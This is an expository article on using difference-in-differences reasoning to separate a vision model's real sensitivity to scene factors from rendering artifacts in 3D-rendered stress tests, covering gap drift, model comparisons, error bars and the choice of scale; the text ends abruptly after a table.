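# Difference-in-differences designs for stress-testing vision models on rendered images

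## Rendered stress tests and the rendering gap

A rendered stress test shows which changes in a scene cause a computer vision model to make mistakes. The tester describes a scene in 3D software, computes an image of it, called a render, and has the model name the object in the image. The tester then changes one property of the scene, called a factor, such as the camera angle or the brightness of a lamp, and runs the model on a new render. Most models tested this way were trained on photographs, so when accuracy falls, the cause may be the changed factor, or the model may be less accurate on renders in general.

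A test with a coffee mug shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They rendered a mug from many viewpoints and calculated how often the classifier was right when each part of the mug's surface was in view. Accuracy fell when the camera could see into the mug.

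Several explanations fit. ResNet-18 may rely on what photographs of mugs usually contain, which an empty mug seen from above lacks. The view may instead provide too little information, since a camera pointing straight down at a mug captures a circle and little of the profile, and a person might hesitate too. The render could also be at fault, either because whoever built the 3D model took less care over the inside than the outside, or because the software computed the light inside the mug badly. If the software is at fault, the result has no bearing on real mugs.

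Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they tested whether a mug's contents affect the prediction. They used only viewpoints that showed the interior and filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was the most likely prediction when the mug held coffee, and adding more water or milk shifted the predictions towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". A poor view of the mug cannot account for these differences, because the viewpoint was fixed while the liquid changed. A faulty render could in principle, if the software imitates coffee well but milk badly.

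### Shortcuts, and why photographs hide them

If ResNet-18 does identify mugs partly by the coffee, it is using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses them elsewhere, because grass predicted "cow" well enough in training. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape and position both gave the right answer on every training image, so the images could not have favoured shape over position. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape.

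An ordinary benchmark has the same weakness as those new images, because its photographs come from much the same sources as the training photographs. A rule based on grass therefore scores well on it. To expose the rule, a tester has to separate the cow from the grass and keep everything else the same.

Photographs rarely let a researcher change one factor while holding the others fixed. Photographing a mug from underneath means lifting it or crouching below a glass table, which also changes the background, the shadows and probably the focus. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) describes lighting, pose, background and object category as inherently entangled in natural images. According to the paper, even ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken specifically to vary viewpoint, rotation and background, has only a few settings per factor and no way to vary one factor alone. *Progress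 and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) considers training on more photographs of oddly posed objects, but judges it practically hard to collect nearly as many as the best networks of the time needed.

### What a renderer takes as input

The introduction to the graphics textbook *Physically Based Rendering* defines rendering as computing an image from a description of a 3D scene. In that description, a mesh gives the object's shape as a net of small flat polygons. A texture is an image that the software wraps around the mesh to give it colour and pattern, and it usually comes with settings for how shiny or rough the material is. The description also includes the camera's position, direction and zoom, the positions and strengths of the lights, and the background behind the object. Because each part is specified separately, the tester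 can change one and leave the others exactly as they were.

Galella and colleagues' rendering software has nine such settings: the camera's azimuth (its angle around the object), elevation, distance and roll; the light's azimuth, elevation and power; and the hue and saturation of the background. The object, its materials and its place at the centre of the scene stay fixed.

However, factors with separate entries may not vary independently. To test the effect of background, Leclerc and colleagues placed objects inside panoramic images of real places, which supplied both the backdrop and the light. Average accuracy in a scene called "gray pier" was a fifth of that in "factory yard". The backdrop or the light that came with it may explain this difference, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone.

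### The rendering gap and the reference condition

The rendering gap is a model's accuracy on photographs minus its accuracy on matching renders, at a given value of the factor. Published figures seldom compare matching images. For sixteen kinds of object, Leclerc and colleagues list ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the class and on renders of one 3D model in an easy pose against white. Accuracy was 42.0% on photographs and 13.4% on renders for the mug, and 84.0% and 17.5% for a bowl. For the lemon, the classifier got every render right but only 76.0% of the photographs. Accuracy is higher on photographs for some objects and on renders for others, partly because the images are not matched. The photographs show many lemons in varied settings, while the renders show a single lemon with nothing around it. A plain backdrop and an easy pose can raise accuracy by more than rendering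 lowers it.

The size of the gap also depends on the renderer. *VoLo* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, used object detectors trained almost entirely on real images. In scenes from MuJoCo-based simulators, which look visibly artificial, one of these detectors often missed or misidentified mugs, plates and baskets. The detectors worked in Isaac Sim, whose path-tracing renderer simulates rays of light to produce nearly photographic images. The same failures occurred in two other sets of MuJoCo scenes, which is decent evidence that the renderer caused them rather than the particular objects.

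Newer models may be less sensitive to unrealistic rendering. *VLAN* (2026), a study of walking directions for people with differing access needs, inserted virtual obstacles such as traffic cones into realistic reconstructions of real places. The obstacles visibly clashed with their surroundings, but the vision-language models tested still mentioned them on 70–96% of pedestrian routes, and the models' descriptions matched the exact obstacle category 61–75% of the time. *VLAN* concludes that the rendering gap was not the bottleneck, which seems fair for giving directions. But these figures don't include results on photographs of real cones in the same spots, so they don't measure the size of the gap.

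The reference condition in a stress test is the factor value from which the tester measures changes, usually an easy and familiar view. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used the upright pose. They rendered 51 everyday objects without backgrounds, upright and rotated, and offered two possible names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. Five image classifiers averaged 99.6% on the upright renders and 67.1% on the rotated ones. The researchers had picked about half of the rotated images because another classifier, EfficientNet, failed on them, which exaggerates the drop. On the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers still averaged only 80.0%.

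This experiment partly separates the explanations that the mug left open. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated renders, so the images contained enough information to identify the objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, scored 97.7%, so a machine could extract that information too. The five classifiers could also handle rendering itself, scoring between 91.1% and 100% on objects within 10 degrees of upright. The average on upright renders was 99.6%, so accuracy on photographs of the same objects could have been at most 0.4 percentage points higher.

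Ollikka and colleagues argue that, since each comparison involves the same object without a background, any difference in performance can only come from the rotation. Rotation was indeed all they changed, but rotating an object also brings different parts of the mesh into view, perhaps parts that its maker finished less carefully. Rotation might therefore lower the score by exposing flaws in the render. The near-perfect scores close to upright cannot rule this out, because they measure the rendering gap only close to upright. The human scores count against it, but not decisively. Ollikka and colleagues themselves suspect that networks depend on details where people depend on overall structure, so a flaw in fine detail could mislead a network without affecting a person's answer.

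Checks on the meshes have a similar limitation. Galella and colleagues ran an automatic search over their nine settings for a render of each object that a standard classifier would label correctly. For all but five of 2,618 meshes, at least one of three classifiers succeeded. The remaining five, mostly long objects such as a bullet train, needed only a closer camera. The search rules out meshes too poor for any classifier to recognise, but a mesh recognised from the front could still have a poorly modelled underside.

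So the tester wants to measure how much of a fall in accuracy is due to the factor, without knowing how large the rendering gap is. Economists have long faced a similar problem, and they usually solve it with difference-in-differences, which compares two changes to remove whatever affects both equally.

### Two states and a minimum wage

The classic example is Card and Krueger's *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994). On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again about eight months after the first survey. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time employee.

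| Average employees per restaurant | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| After the rise | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Change | +0.6 | −2.1 |

Comparing the two states only after the rise doesn't isolate the effect of the higher wage, because their restaurants were then almost the same size but New Jersey's had started out about three employees smaller. Looking at New Jersey alone shows a gain of 0.6 employees, but this mixes the effect of the wage with that of a worsening regional economy. Card and Krueger instead compared the changes in the two states. Pennsylvania's restaurants lost 2.1 employees while New Jersey's gained 0.6, a difference of 2.7, or 2.76 before rounding. Subtracting each state's starting level removes the lasting difference in restaurant size, and subtracting Pennsylvania's change removes the effects of the season and the slump, to the extent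 that they affected both states equally.

Difference-in-differences relies on what economists call parallel trends, the assumption that without the new minimum wage, average employment in New Jersey would have changed by the same amount as it did in Pennsylvania. Employment levels in the two states may differ by any amount. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method tolerates bias if it is the same in both periods. We can't check the assumption directly because we can't observe what employment in New Jersey would have been in late 1992 without the increase.

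We can still look for evidence against the parallel-trends assumption, however. Some New Jersey restaurants already paid $5.00 or more, so the law barely affected them, and if the two states were on parallel paths, these restaurants should have fared like Pennsylvania's. They lost 2.16 employees on average, against 2.28 among Pennsylvania restaurants with complete data. But unemployment rose more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania during 1992, which by itself would have held down New Jersey's employment and made the estimate too low. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* later disputed the accuracy of the survey data, an objection that differencing cannot address. Using payroll records from 230 restaurants, it found that changes in employment varied about three times as much in the telephone survey as in the payrolls.

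### From states to images

In a rendered stress test, factor value takes the place of time, and photographs and renders are the two groups, like the two states. The mug seen from the side is the reference condition and corresponds to the months before the law, while the mug seen from above corresponds to the months after. A classifier may score far lower on renders than on photographs, just as New Jersey's restaurants could be smaller than Pennsylvania's, and the comparison remains valid. It does require accuracy to change by the same amount in both kinds of image when the camera moves from the side to above. This version of parallel trends is called the constant-gap assumption, the assumption that the rendering gap is the same at every factor value under comparison.

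The analogy is imperfect because Card and Krueger wanted the difference between the two changes, which was their estimate of the wage rise's effect, whereas someone testing a vision model hopes it is zero. For the tester, this difference is the gap drift, the amount by which the rendering gap changes between one factor value and the other. Card and Krueger also had all four averages. The tester usually has the two from renders but lacks photographs from above, whose scarcity was one reason for rendering. So the tester has to use the within-render contrast, which is accuracy on renders at the new factor value minus accuracy on renders at the reference condition, in place of the unmeasured change in accuracy on photographs.

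In an invented example, a classifier correctly names 65% of rendered mugs seen from the side and 45% seen from above. If it would score 80% and 60% on photographs, the rendering gap is 15 points at both angles, and the whole 20-point drop reflects how the classifier handles the view. If it would instead score 80% and 75% on photographs, the gap doubles to 30 points from above, and only 5 points of the drop come from the change in view. The rendered scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. A renderer that made every image slightly too smooth might well produce the steady gap. A rendered mug with no texture on its inside would produce the growing gap, because the flaw is hidden from the side but fills the middle of the image from above.

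## What subtraction within renders cancels, and what it assumes

When changing a factor lowers accuracy on renders, the drop equals the drop a tester would have found on photographs plus any growth in the rendering gap (accuracy on photographs minus accuracy on renders). The proof uses four accuracies, one for each combination of image type and factor value.

| | Reference condition | Changed factor |
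|---|---|---|
| Photographs | P0 | P1 |
| Renders | R0 | R1 |
| Rendering gap | g0 = P0 − R0 | g1 = P1 − R1 |

By definition, R0 = P0 − g0 and R1 = P1 − g1. Subtracting the first from the second gives

R1 − R0 = (P1 − P0) − (g1 − g0)

The left side is the within-render contrast. On the right, P1 − P0 is the real contrast, meaning the change in accuracy on photographs, and g1 − g0 is the gap drift. The equation holds for any four numbers, but the tester makes an assumption by taking R1 − R0 as an estimate of P1 − P0, which is correct only if g1 equals g0. If the gap stays the same, it cancels whatever its size or sign. It can even favour renders, as with the lemon that ResNet-18 recognised more often in renders than in photographs.

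A tester with no photographs knows only R0 and R1, and so can compute only one difference, R1 − R0. The constant-gap assumption is that the change on photographs, P1 − P0, is the same. Roth and colleagues describe parallel trends in economics as a way to estimate one group's unobserved average by adding the other group's change to the first group's starting level. For images, this means estimating P1 as P0 + (R1 − R0). If a classifier scores 90% on photographs of mugs seen from the side, and its score on renders falls from 60% to 40% when the camera moves above the mug, the estimate for photographs from above is 70%. Photographs at the reference condition are usually easy to find, because the tester chose a familiar view. Without them, the tester can still estimate the change in accuracy on photographs, but not the resulting accuracy.

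Roth and colleagues also give a simple model in which parallel trends hold. Each outcome is the sum of a term for the unit, a term for the period and noise unrelated to the treatment. In the equivalent model for images, accuracy is the sum of a term for the image type and a term for the factor value, with no extra term for combinations of the two. The mug with the untextured inside doesn't fit this model, because its flaw matters only when the image is a render and the view is from above.

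In the invented figures below, all in percentages or percentage points, the gap starts at 30 points each time.

| | Photographs | Renders | Gap | Drop on photographs | Drop on renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 90 → 70 | 60 → 40 | 30 → 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Growing gap | 90 → 70 | 60 → 25 | 30 → 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Shrinking gap | 90 → 60 | 60 → 55 | 30 → 5 | 30 | 5 |

With a growing gap, 15 of the 35 points are an artifact of rendering. A shrinking gap hides most of a real failure. Suppose the classifier relies on fine texture, which the renderer blurs. Close up, the blur lowers accuracy by 30 points. When the camera moves far away, the texture becomes too small to see even in photographs, so accuracy on photographs falls sharply. Accuracy on renders falls only 5 points, because the blur had already removed most of the texture. A tester who trusted that 5-point drop would conclude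 that the classifier is robust to distance.

The gap only has to stay constant on average over the objects in the test. If moving the camera raises the gap for half the mugs and lowers it equally for the rest, the average contrast is still right, although the contrast for any one mug is wrong. The gap also has to be constant in percentage points, because these subtractions use percentage points. Such a gap will generally not be constant as a ratio or in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

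### What remains when the gap is constant

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, relied on this kind of cancellation to compare image classifiers. They placed 92 object models in a virtual kitchen, changed one property at a time, and measured how often a classifier that was right in an easy reference view stayed right. They argue that this sets aside the gap between synthetic and real images. That holds if the gap stays constant, but even then the real contrast has more than one cause.

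The classifiers did worse when the camera circled to the far side of the objects. Ruiz and colleagues say this is partly because rear views, such as the back of a microwave, are rare, and partly because some of the lighting was so strong that it overexposed the scene and removed detail. The back of a microwave is also uninformative, with no door or keypad in view. A photograph of it would be just as unfamiliar and uninformative, so subtracting the rendering gap cannot separate the two problems.

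One way to separate them on paper is to imagine the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the photographs alone. Call this ceiling U0 at the reference condition and U1 after the change. Then

P1 − P0 = (U1 − U0) + [(P1 − U1) − (P0 − U0)]

The first term is the information the change removed from the image. The term in square brackets is the change in how far the classifier's accuracy falls below the ceiling, the best accuracy the image allows. This term includes the effect of shortcuts, since a classifier that identifies mugs by their coffee does worse on an empty mug even when its shape is plainly visible. If accuracy on photographs falls from 90% to 70% while the ceiling falls from 100% to 85%, lost information accounts for 15 of the 20 points and the classifier's weakness for 5. In a scene with almost no light, the ceiling drops to chance, so even a huge fall in accuracy is not evidence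 of a shortcut.

A within-render contrast therefore combines lost information, a growing shortfall in the classifier and gap drift. A tester can estimate the lost information by asking people to name the same images, but the estimate depends on how long they see each image. With unlimited time, participants in the study by Ollikka and colleagues did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. At 40 milliseconds per image, accuracy was 90.2% on upright objects and 69.8% on rotated ones. At 150 milliseconds, it was 98.0% and 88.4%. A tester who used only the 40-millisecond exposure would wrongly conclude that rotation had removed about 20 points' worth of information.

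Human scores on renders also can't show whether information is missing because of the view or because the renderer failed to include it. If the inside of a rendered mug lacks its texture, people may make mistakes too. The tester would then attribute the drop to an uninformative view, even though a photograph from the same angle would have been clear.

### Comparing two models

Many testers mainly want to know which of two models copes better with a change. This comparison can tolerate gap drift, as long as the drift is the same for both models. Writing Δ for the change from the reference condition and applying the equation to models A and B gives

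ΔR(A) − ΔR(B) = [ΔP(A) − ΔP(B)] − [Δg(A) − Δg(B)]

The last bracket is zero whenever the two drifts are equal, however large they are. This comparison is a difference-in-differences, with the two models as the groups and the factor value in place of time. Economists rely on the same kind of cancellation in the triple difference, which subtracts one difference-in-differences from another. *The triple difference estimator* (Olden and Møen, 2022) showed that this needs only one parallel-trends assumption, not two, because the subtraction removes the bias if it is equal in both estimates.

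Some invented figures show the benefit and the risk.

| | Photographs | Gap | Renders | Change on renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 → 70 | 30 → 45 | 60 → 25 | −35 |
| Model B, same drift | 85 → 75 | 20 → 35 | 65 → 40 | −25 |
| Model B, larger drift | 85 → 75 | 20 → 50 | 65 → 25 | −40 |

On photographs, model A loses 20 points and model B loses 10. If drift makes the renders exaggerate both losses by 15 points, the drift cancels in the subtraction, and A still appears to lose 10 points more than B. If drift exaggerates B's loss by 15 points more than A's, B appears to lose 5 points more than A, which reverses the true order. Lost information cancels as equal drift does, because the ceiling it puts on accuracy depends on the images and not on the model.

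Equal drift is a weaker requirement than no drift, and it is plausible when a fault removes something that both models use equally. But models differ in what they use, so a missing texture will hurt a model that depends on texture more than it hurts one that depends on outline. Testers often compare models because they suspect such differences. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns similarly that triple differences may stay biased if the sources of non-parallel trends differ between the two comparisons.

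Some evidence suggests that rendering affects some models more than others. Ruiz and colleagues paired ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with Swin, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. The "small" versions scored 83.1% and 83.2% on ImageNet photographs, but 27.7% and 22.1% on the rendered kitchen scenes. Those scenes include all the difficult views, so the difference between the models could come from the views rather than from rendering. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that two models with the same accuracy on photographs have the same gap.

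*3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence from a different task. It tested eight vision-language models on finding defects in computer-generated 3D objects, varying the camera layout, the prompt and the kind of image, such as colour renders or depth maps. The strongest two-way interaction was between the model and the kind of image, so displaying the same object differently could help one model and hurt another. Replacing colour with depth is a much bigger change than a slightly wrong shadow, but the result is evidence against assuming equal drift by default.

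The two models also need to be tested on the same objects. *Conditional Triple Difference-in-Differences* (2025) shows that the biases in a triple difference fail to cancel when the groups differ in their make-up. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) reports that correcting for such differences takes three difference-in-differences terms rather than two, and that simply subtracting one from another can give badly biased results. Running both models on identical renders avoids the problem. Limiting each model's results to the renders it named correctly at the reference condition brings the problem back, because the two models may then start from different sets of objects.

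Even a valid comparison gives only the difference between the models. If both depend equally on coffee to recognise mugs, they lose the same number of points when the coffee disappears, and the result is zero.

### The same problem in rendered price charts

Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, formally analyzes what comparing paired synthetic images can establish. The images are candlestick charts, in which each bar shows the opening, highest, lowest and closing price for one period. Wang asks whether vision-language models read the signals that chart analysts look for or just extrapolate the past trend.

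This is hard to answer with real price histories, because the signals tend to appear where the trends do. A breakout, for example, is a move outside the recent price range and usually comes at the end of a trend. Wang proves that there are cases in which the two cues disagree on only a fraction ε of charts and any test on m real charts has a worst-case error rate of at least (1 − mε)/2. In such a case, if the cues disagree on one chart in a thousand, a test with a hundred charts has a worst-case error rate of at least 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

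Wang therefore made pairs of charts that differ only in the signal. To turn a confirmed breakout into a failed one, the software lowers the last closing price and the last volume bar before it draws the chart, and leaves the older bars and the drawing style alone. A model that looks only at the earlier trend should give both charts the same probability of a price rise. Wang writes the difference between a model's answers to the two charts as

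D = ζ(X) + a(X) + noise

where X stands for recorded background features of the chart. The semantic part, ζ(X), is the model's response to the meaning of the edit. The artifact part, a(X), is its response to traces of the chart's artificial origin. Averaging over many pairs removes the noise but leaves the sum of the other two. The average equals the semantic part only under a further condition. Either the artifacts must be pair-invariant, so that they affect both charts equally and drop out, or the tester must measure the artifact part in a control comparison and subtract it.

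These conditions also apply to rendered objects, with the real contrast replacing ζ and the negative of the gap drift replacing a. Pair-invariant artifacts correspond to a constant gap, and control objects could supply the control comparison. The match is not exact, because Wang's software draws real and edited price histories in the same way, so any artifact there comes from how the data were made. In a rendered stress test, an artifact can come from the drawing itself.

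Given one chart with an inserted signal and one without, a classifier could tell which was which about 93% of the time, so Wang had reason to worry about artifacts. Wang used overlap weighting to check whether this difference mattered. A statistical model estimated e(X), the probability that a chart with background X came from the set with inserted signals. Each pair received a weight of 1 − e(X), so a pair with e(X) = 0.95 counted for 0.05 and one with e(X) = 0.4 counted for 0.6. The weighted average therefore describes charts that look much like real ones. Weighting reduced the effective sample size from roughly 350 pairs to about 208.

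The seven models moved their probabilities in the direction the chart rules imply in 43–51% of pairs before weighting and 41–51% after, counting ties as half. Chance is 50%. A model Wang trained on the rules scored 91% on the same pairs, so the edits were visible enough to detect. These results are good evidence that unusual backgrounds were not hiding an ability to read the signals.

The weighting did change scores on another measure, which ranks charts from all the pairs together instead of comparing the two within each pair. The models' scores fell from 0.47–0.52 to 0.31–0.34, where chance is 0.5. Wang reasonably calls the finding stable because the models still failed to recover the signals, but the fall suggests that backgrounds do influence the answers when charts are not compared within pairs.

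Wang also says that overlap weighting changes how much each chart counts but does not remove a(X). An artifact remains if the recorded features miss it or if it affects only one chart in a pair. This limit would be severe for renders. A tester could train a classifier to distinguish renders from photographs and give more weight to the renders that look more like photographs, but if nearly all the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, almost no weight would be left. Wang computed each pair's weight from the unedited chart, which corresponds here to the render at the reference condition. If the reference is a side view, a mug with an untextured inside might look perfectly photographic and get a high weight, even though its flaw is visible only from above.

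### Estimating the contrast

The most precise way to estimate a within-render contrast is to render every asset (a mesh with its textures) at both factor values and keep everything else fixed. That includes the random seed, which determines the software's random choices, such as which light rays to trace or where to put other objects. If the tester instead rendered 20 mugs from the side and a different 20 from above, one group might contain mugs that are easier for the model.

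Pairing also reduces random error. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for two language models that answer the same questions, and it also applies to one vision model at two factor values. If the scores at the two values have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so the tester needs half as many assets for the same precision.

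The tester also has to decide whether to vary one factor at a time or combine them. *PUG* (2023), a family of datasets made with a video-game engine, includes both designs. Its animal dataset has 215,040 images, which cover every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. Its ImageNet dataset has 724 assets and more factors, but changes only one factor at a time, which takes 88,328 images, or 122 per asset. Combining all of its factors would take about 6.6 billion images. The animal dataset took around an hour to render on 64 graphics processors, and at that speed 6.6 billion images would take three and a half years.

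Varying one factor at a time measures each effect only where the other factors are at their reference values. A classifier might recognise a mug from above and also in dim light, yet fail when the two are combined. Crossed designs can detect this. Galella and colleagues used a compromise, Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of samples evenly over the range of every setting. They rendered each mesh 5,000 times with different combinations of their nine settings. To capture curved effects and interactions, they fitted a regression that included the square of each setting and the product of every pair. In this regression, the classifiers' margin for the right answer fell disproportionately at very low and very high camera angles, a pattern that a straight line could not fit.

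Crossing factors requires a stronger assumption about the renderer, however. When factors are varied one at a time, the gap has to stay constant only as each factor moves away from the reference condition. In a crossed design, it also has to stay constant, at least on average, across combinations such as a dim lamp with a camera directly overhead, where separate rendering faults may add up. *PUG* argues that, because the animal is identical in every scene, a model that recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum must have failed because of the background. This is true of the rendered elephant, but extending it to photographs requires the gap to be the same on the road and in the museum.

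Both designs produce many renders of each asset, and these are not independent evidence. If a classifier fails on one badly lit render of an odd-looking mug, it will probably fail on the next. The remedy is to cluster standard errors by asset, treating all the renders of an asset as one group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, compared with treating every question as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles clustering by resampling whole clusters instead of single observations. Zhao and colleagues likewise resampled by asset, so their 5.4 million scored judgements count as evidence from 1,006 independent objects. In the kitchen scenes of Ruiz and colleagues, 272,000 images show only 92 object models.

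When every asset has the same number of paired renders, the tester can calculate the standard error by averaging the change in accuracy for each asset, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of assets. Suppose a test has 40 mugs under 100 lighting set-ups, and moving the camera above the mug lowers accuracy by 20 points on average. If the standard deviation between mugs is 30 points, the standard error is 4.7 points and the 95% interval is roughly 11 to 29. Treating the 4,000 pairs as independent could easily give a standard error of about 1 point and an interval from 18 to 22. Adding mugs would narrow the correct interval, but adding lighting set-ups would barely change it, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between mugs.

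Testing more mugs, though, reduces the sampling error but not the gap drift. In the example where the gap grows from 30 to 45 points, a larger test would estimate the 35-point drop on renders more precisely, but the drop on photographs would still be 20 points.

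## Why the answer depends on the scale: accuracy, ratios and log-odds

A tester who assumes a constant rendering gap has to choose a scale, and the choice can change the answer a lot. A gap that is constant in percentage points will usually change in log-odds, and vice versa.

The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a classifier with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 and one with 80% accuracy has odds of 4. If moving the camera above a mug lowers accuracy on photographs from 90% to 80%, the move multiplies the odds by 4/9. Suppose the gap between photographs and renders is constant in log-odds, so that the move multiplies the odds on renders by 4/9 too. A classifier that scores 60% on renders from the side has odds of 1.5 there and 2/3 from above, so its accuracy falls to 40%. If it scores only 5% from the side, its odds fall from 1/19 to 4/171 and its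 accuracy to about 2.3%. The same odds ratio therefore produces a drop of 10, 20 or 2.7 points, depending on the starting accuracy.

Rendering might instead multiply accuracy by a constant. Accuracy on photographs from above is 8/9 of accuracy from the side, so the same ratio would hold for renders. An accuracy of 60% on renders from the side would then fall 6.7 points to 53.3% from above, and 5% would fall 0.6 points to 4.4%. A constant ratio is still ambiguous, because a tester could count mistakes instead of right answers. Switching from the side view to the view from above doubles the error rate on photographs from 10% to 20%, and doubling it on renders would lower accuracy from 60% to 20%.

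Testers usually have to infer accuracy on photographs from accuracy on renders. In the earlier example, a classifier scored 90% on photographs of a mug taken from the side. On renders, it scored 60% from the side and 40% from above. The estimate of 70% for photographs from above holds only if the gap between photographs and renders is the same number of percentage points at both angles, and the other scales give different estimates.

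| What stays constant | Estimated accuracy on photographs from above | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 70% | 20 points |
| Ratio of accuracies | 60% | 30 points |
| Gap in log-odds | 80% | 10 points |

The three measurements alone give no reason to prefer one row to another.

Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, points out that parallel trends on one scale rule out parallel trends on a nonlinear transformation of it, except in special cases, such as when the groups start at the same level or the comparison group doesn't change. For images, this means there is no rendering gap or the factor has no effect, and in either case the tester would hardly need the method. Trends can also be parallel on both scales by coincidence. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on photographs and from 20% to 10% on renders, both lose 10 points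 and both have an odds ratio of 4/9, because log-odds are symmetrical around 50%.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, which limits how far it can drop on renders. ResNet-18, for example, scored only 13.4% on the easy mug renders. If some change cost it 20 points on photographs, a constant gap in percentage points would require an accuracy of −6.6% on the renders. Barkowski treats such impossible predictions as part of the evidence about parallel trends. Where they are likely, the assumption was not credible on that scale to begin with, and it does not seem credible for the mug.

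A small drop in accuracy is also weak evidence of robustness when accuracy is already near the floor. A fall from 5% to 2.3% loses more than half of the correct answers, but in a test with 40 mugs that is a difference of about one mug. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (*On the interpretation of removable interactions*, 2011) warn that tests near chance or near a perfect score have too little statistical power to support a claim of no effect. Published pose and lighting tests include scores this low.

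The opposite problem arises when accuracy is near 100%, because a tiny gap in percentage points can be a large gap in log-odds. Suppose the five classifiers that averaged 99.6% on Ollikka and colleagues' upright renders would have scored 99.96% on matching photographs. The odds of a correct answer would then be about ten times higher on photographs than on renders. The classifiers scored 67.1% on renders of rotated objects, so if the same ratio held there, they would score about 95% on rotated photographs. Most of the apparent failure would come from rendering, even though the gap at the upright pose was less than half a point. There is no evidence that the classifiers would have scored 99.96% on photographs, but their near-perfect scores on upright renders don't rule it out.

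That calculation used a floor of zero, but guessing between two names, as in this experiment, scores 50%. A common correction replaces accuracy p with (p − c)/(1 − c), where c is the score from guessing, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy still scores 1. The correction changes the estimate for rotated photographs from 95% to 92%. With a thousand possible labels, guessing scores 0.1%, so the correction hardly matters.

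### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Gap drift is an interaction between image type and factor value, and psychologists have argued for decades about when such interactions mean anything. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because recall may not rise in a straight line with the quality of the stored information, which is what the researcher wants to know about. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating recall to quality. Forgetting in that condition was faster under two of the curves, equally fast under one, and slower under the other.

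Wagenmakers and colleagues give an everyday example. On a 100 km drive, going at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while going at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h, so the interaction appears in travel time but not in speed.

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. A crossover, in which the two image types swap order, is not removable. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on photographs and from 80% to 70% on renders, photographs are ahead at the reference condition and behind after the change. Every order-preserving scale keeps this reversal, so none makes the gap constant. An interaction is also not removable if the factor lowers accuracy on photographs but raises it on renders. *Buy three but get only two* turns this into a quick rule for two-by-two tables, which is that the smallest of the three effects (the row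 effect, the column effect and their interaction) is always uninterpretable.

A change of scale can remove most of the gap drift that worries testers. In the earlier invented examples, where the gap grew from 30 to 45 points or shrank from 30 to 5, photographs scored higher throughout and the factor lowered accuracy on both kinds of image. For each example, some scale makes the gap constant. The renderer may still be flawed, since there may be no other reason to use that scale, and a mug with an untextured inside is still wrong. But a tester cannot call a gap constant or growing without naming the scale.

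Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline class for interactions in which one of the comparisons shows no difference. If a factor lowers accuracy on photographs from 90% to 60% and leaves accuracy on renders at exactly 2%, no change of scale can remove the interaction. But accuracy on renders may be too close to the floor for any effect to appear, and they use the borderline label to discourage strong claims in such cases. Clear crossovers seem to be uncommon. Among 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four as nonremovable. When they showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, an example of a removable interaction, only four recognised it as one.

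When both variables have three or more values, an interaction can be impossible to remove even without a crossover. Loftus gives a set of figures with this property; the labels used here are invented.

| Accuracy, % | Reference view | Tilted view | View from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Path-traced renders | 65 | 50 | 45 |
| Simple renders | 55 | 35 | 10 |

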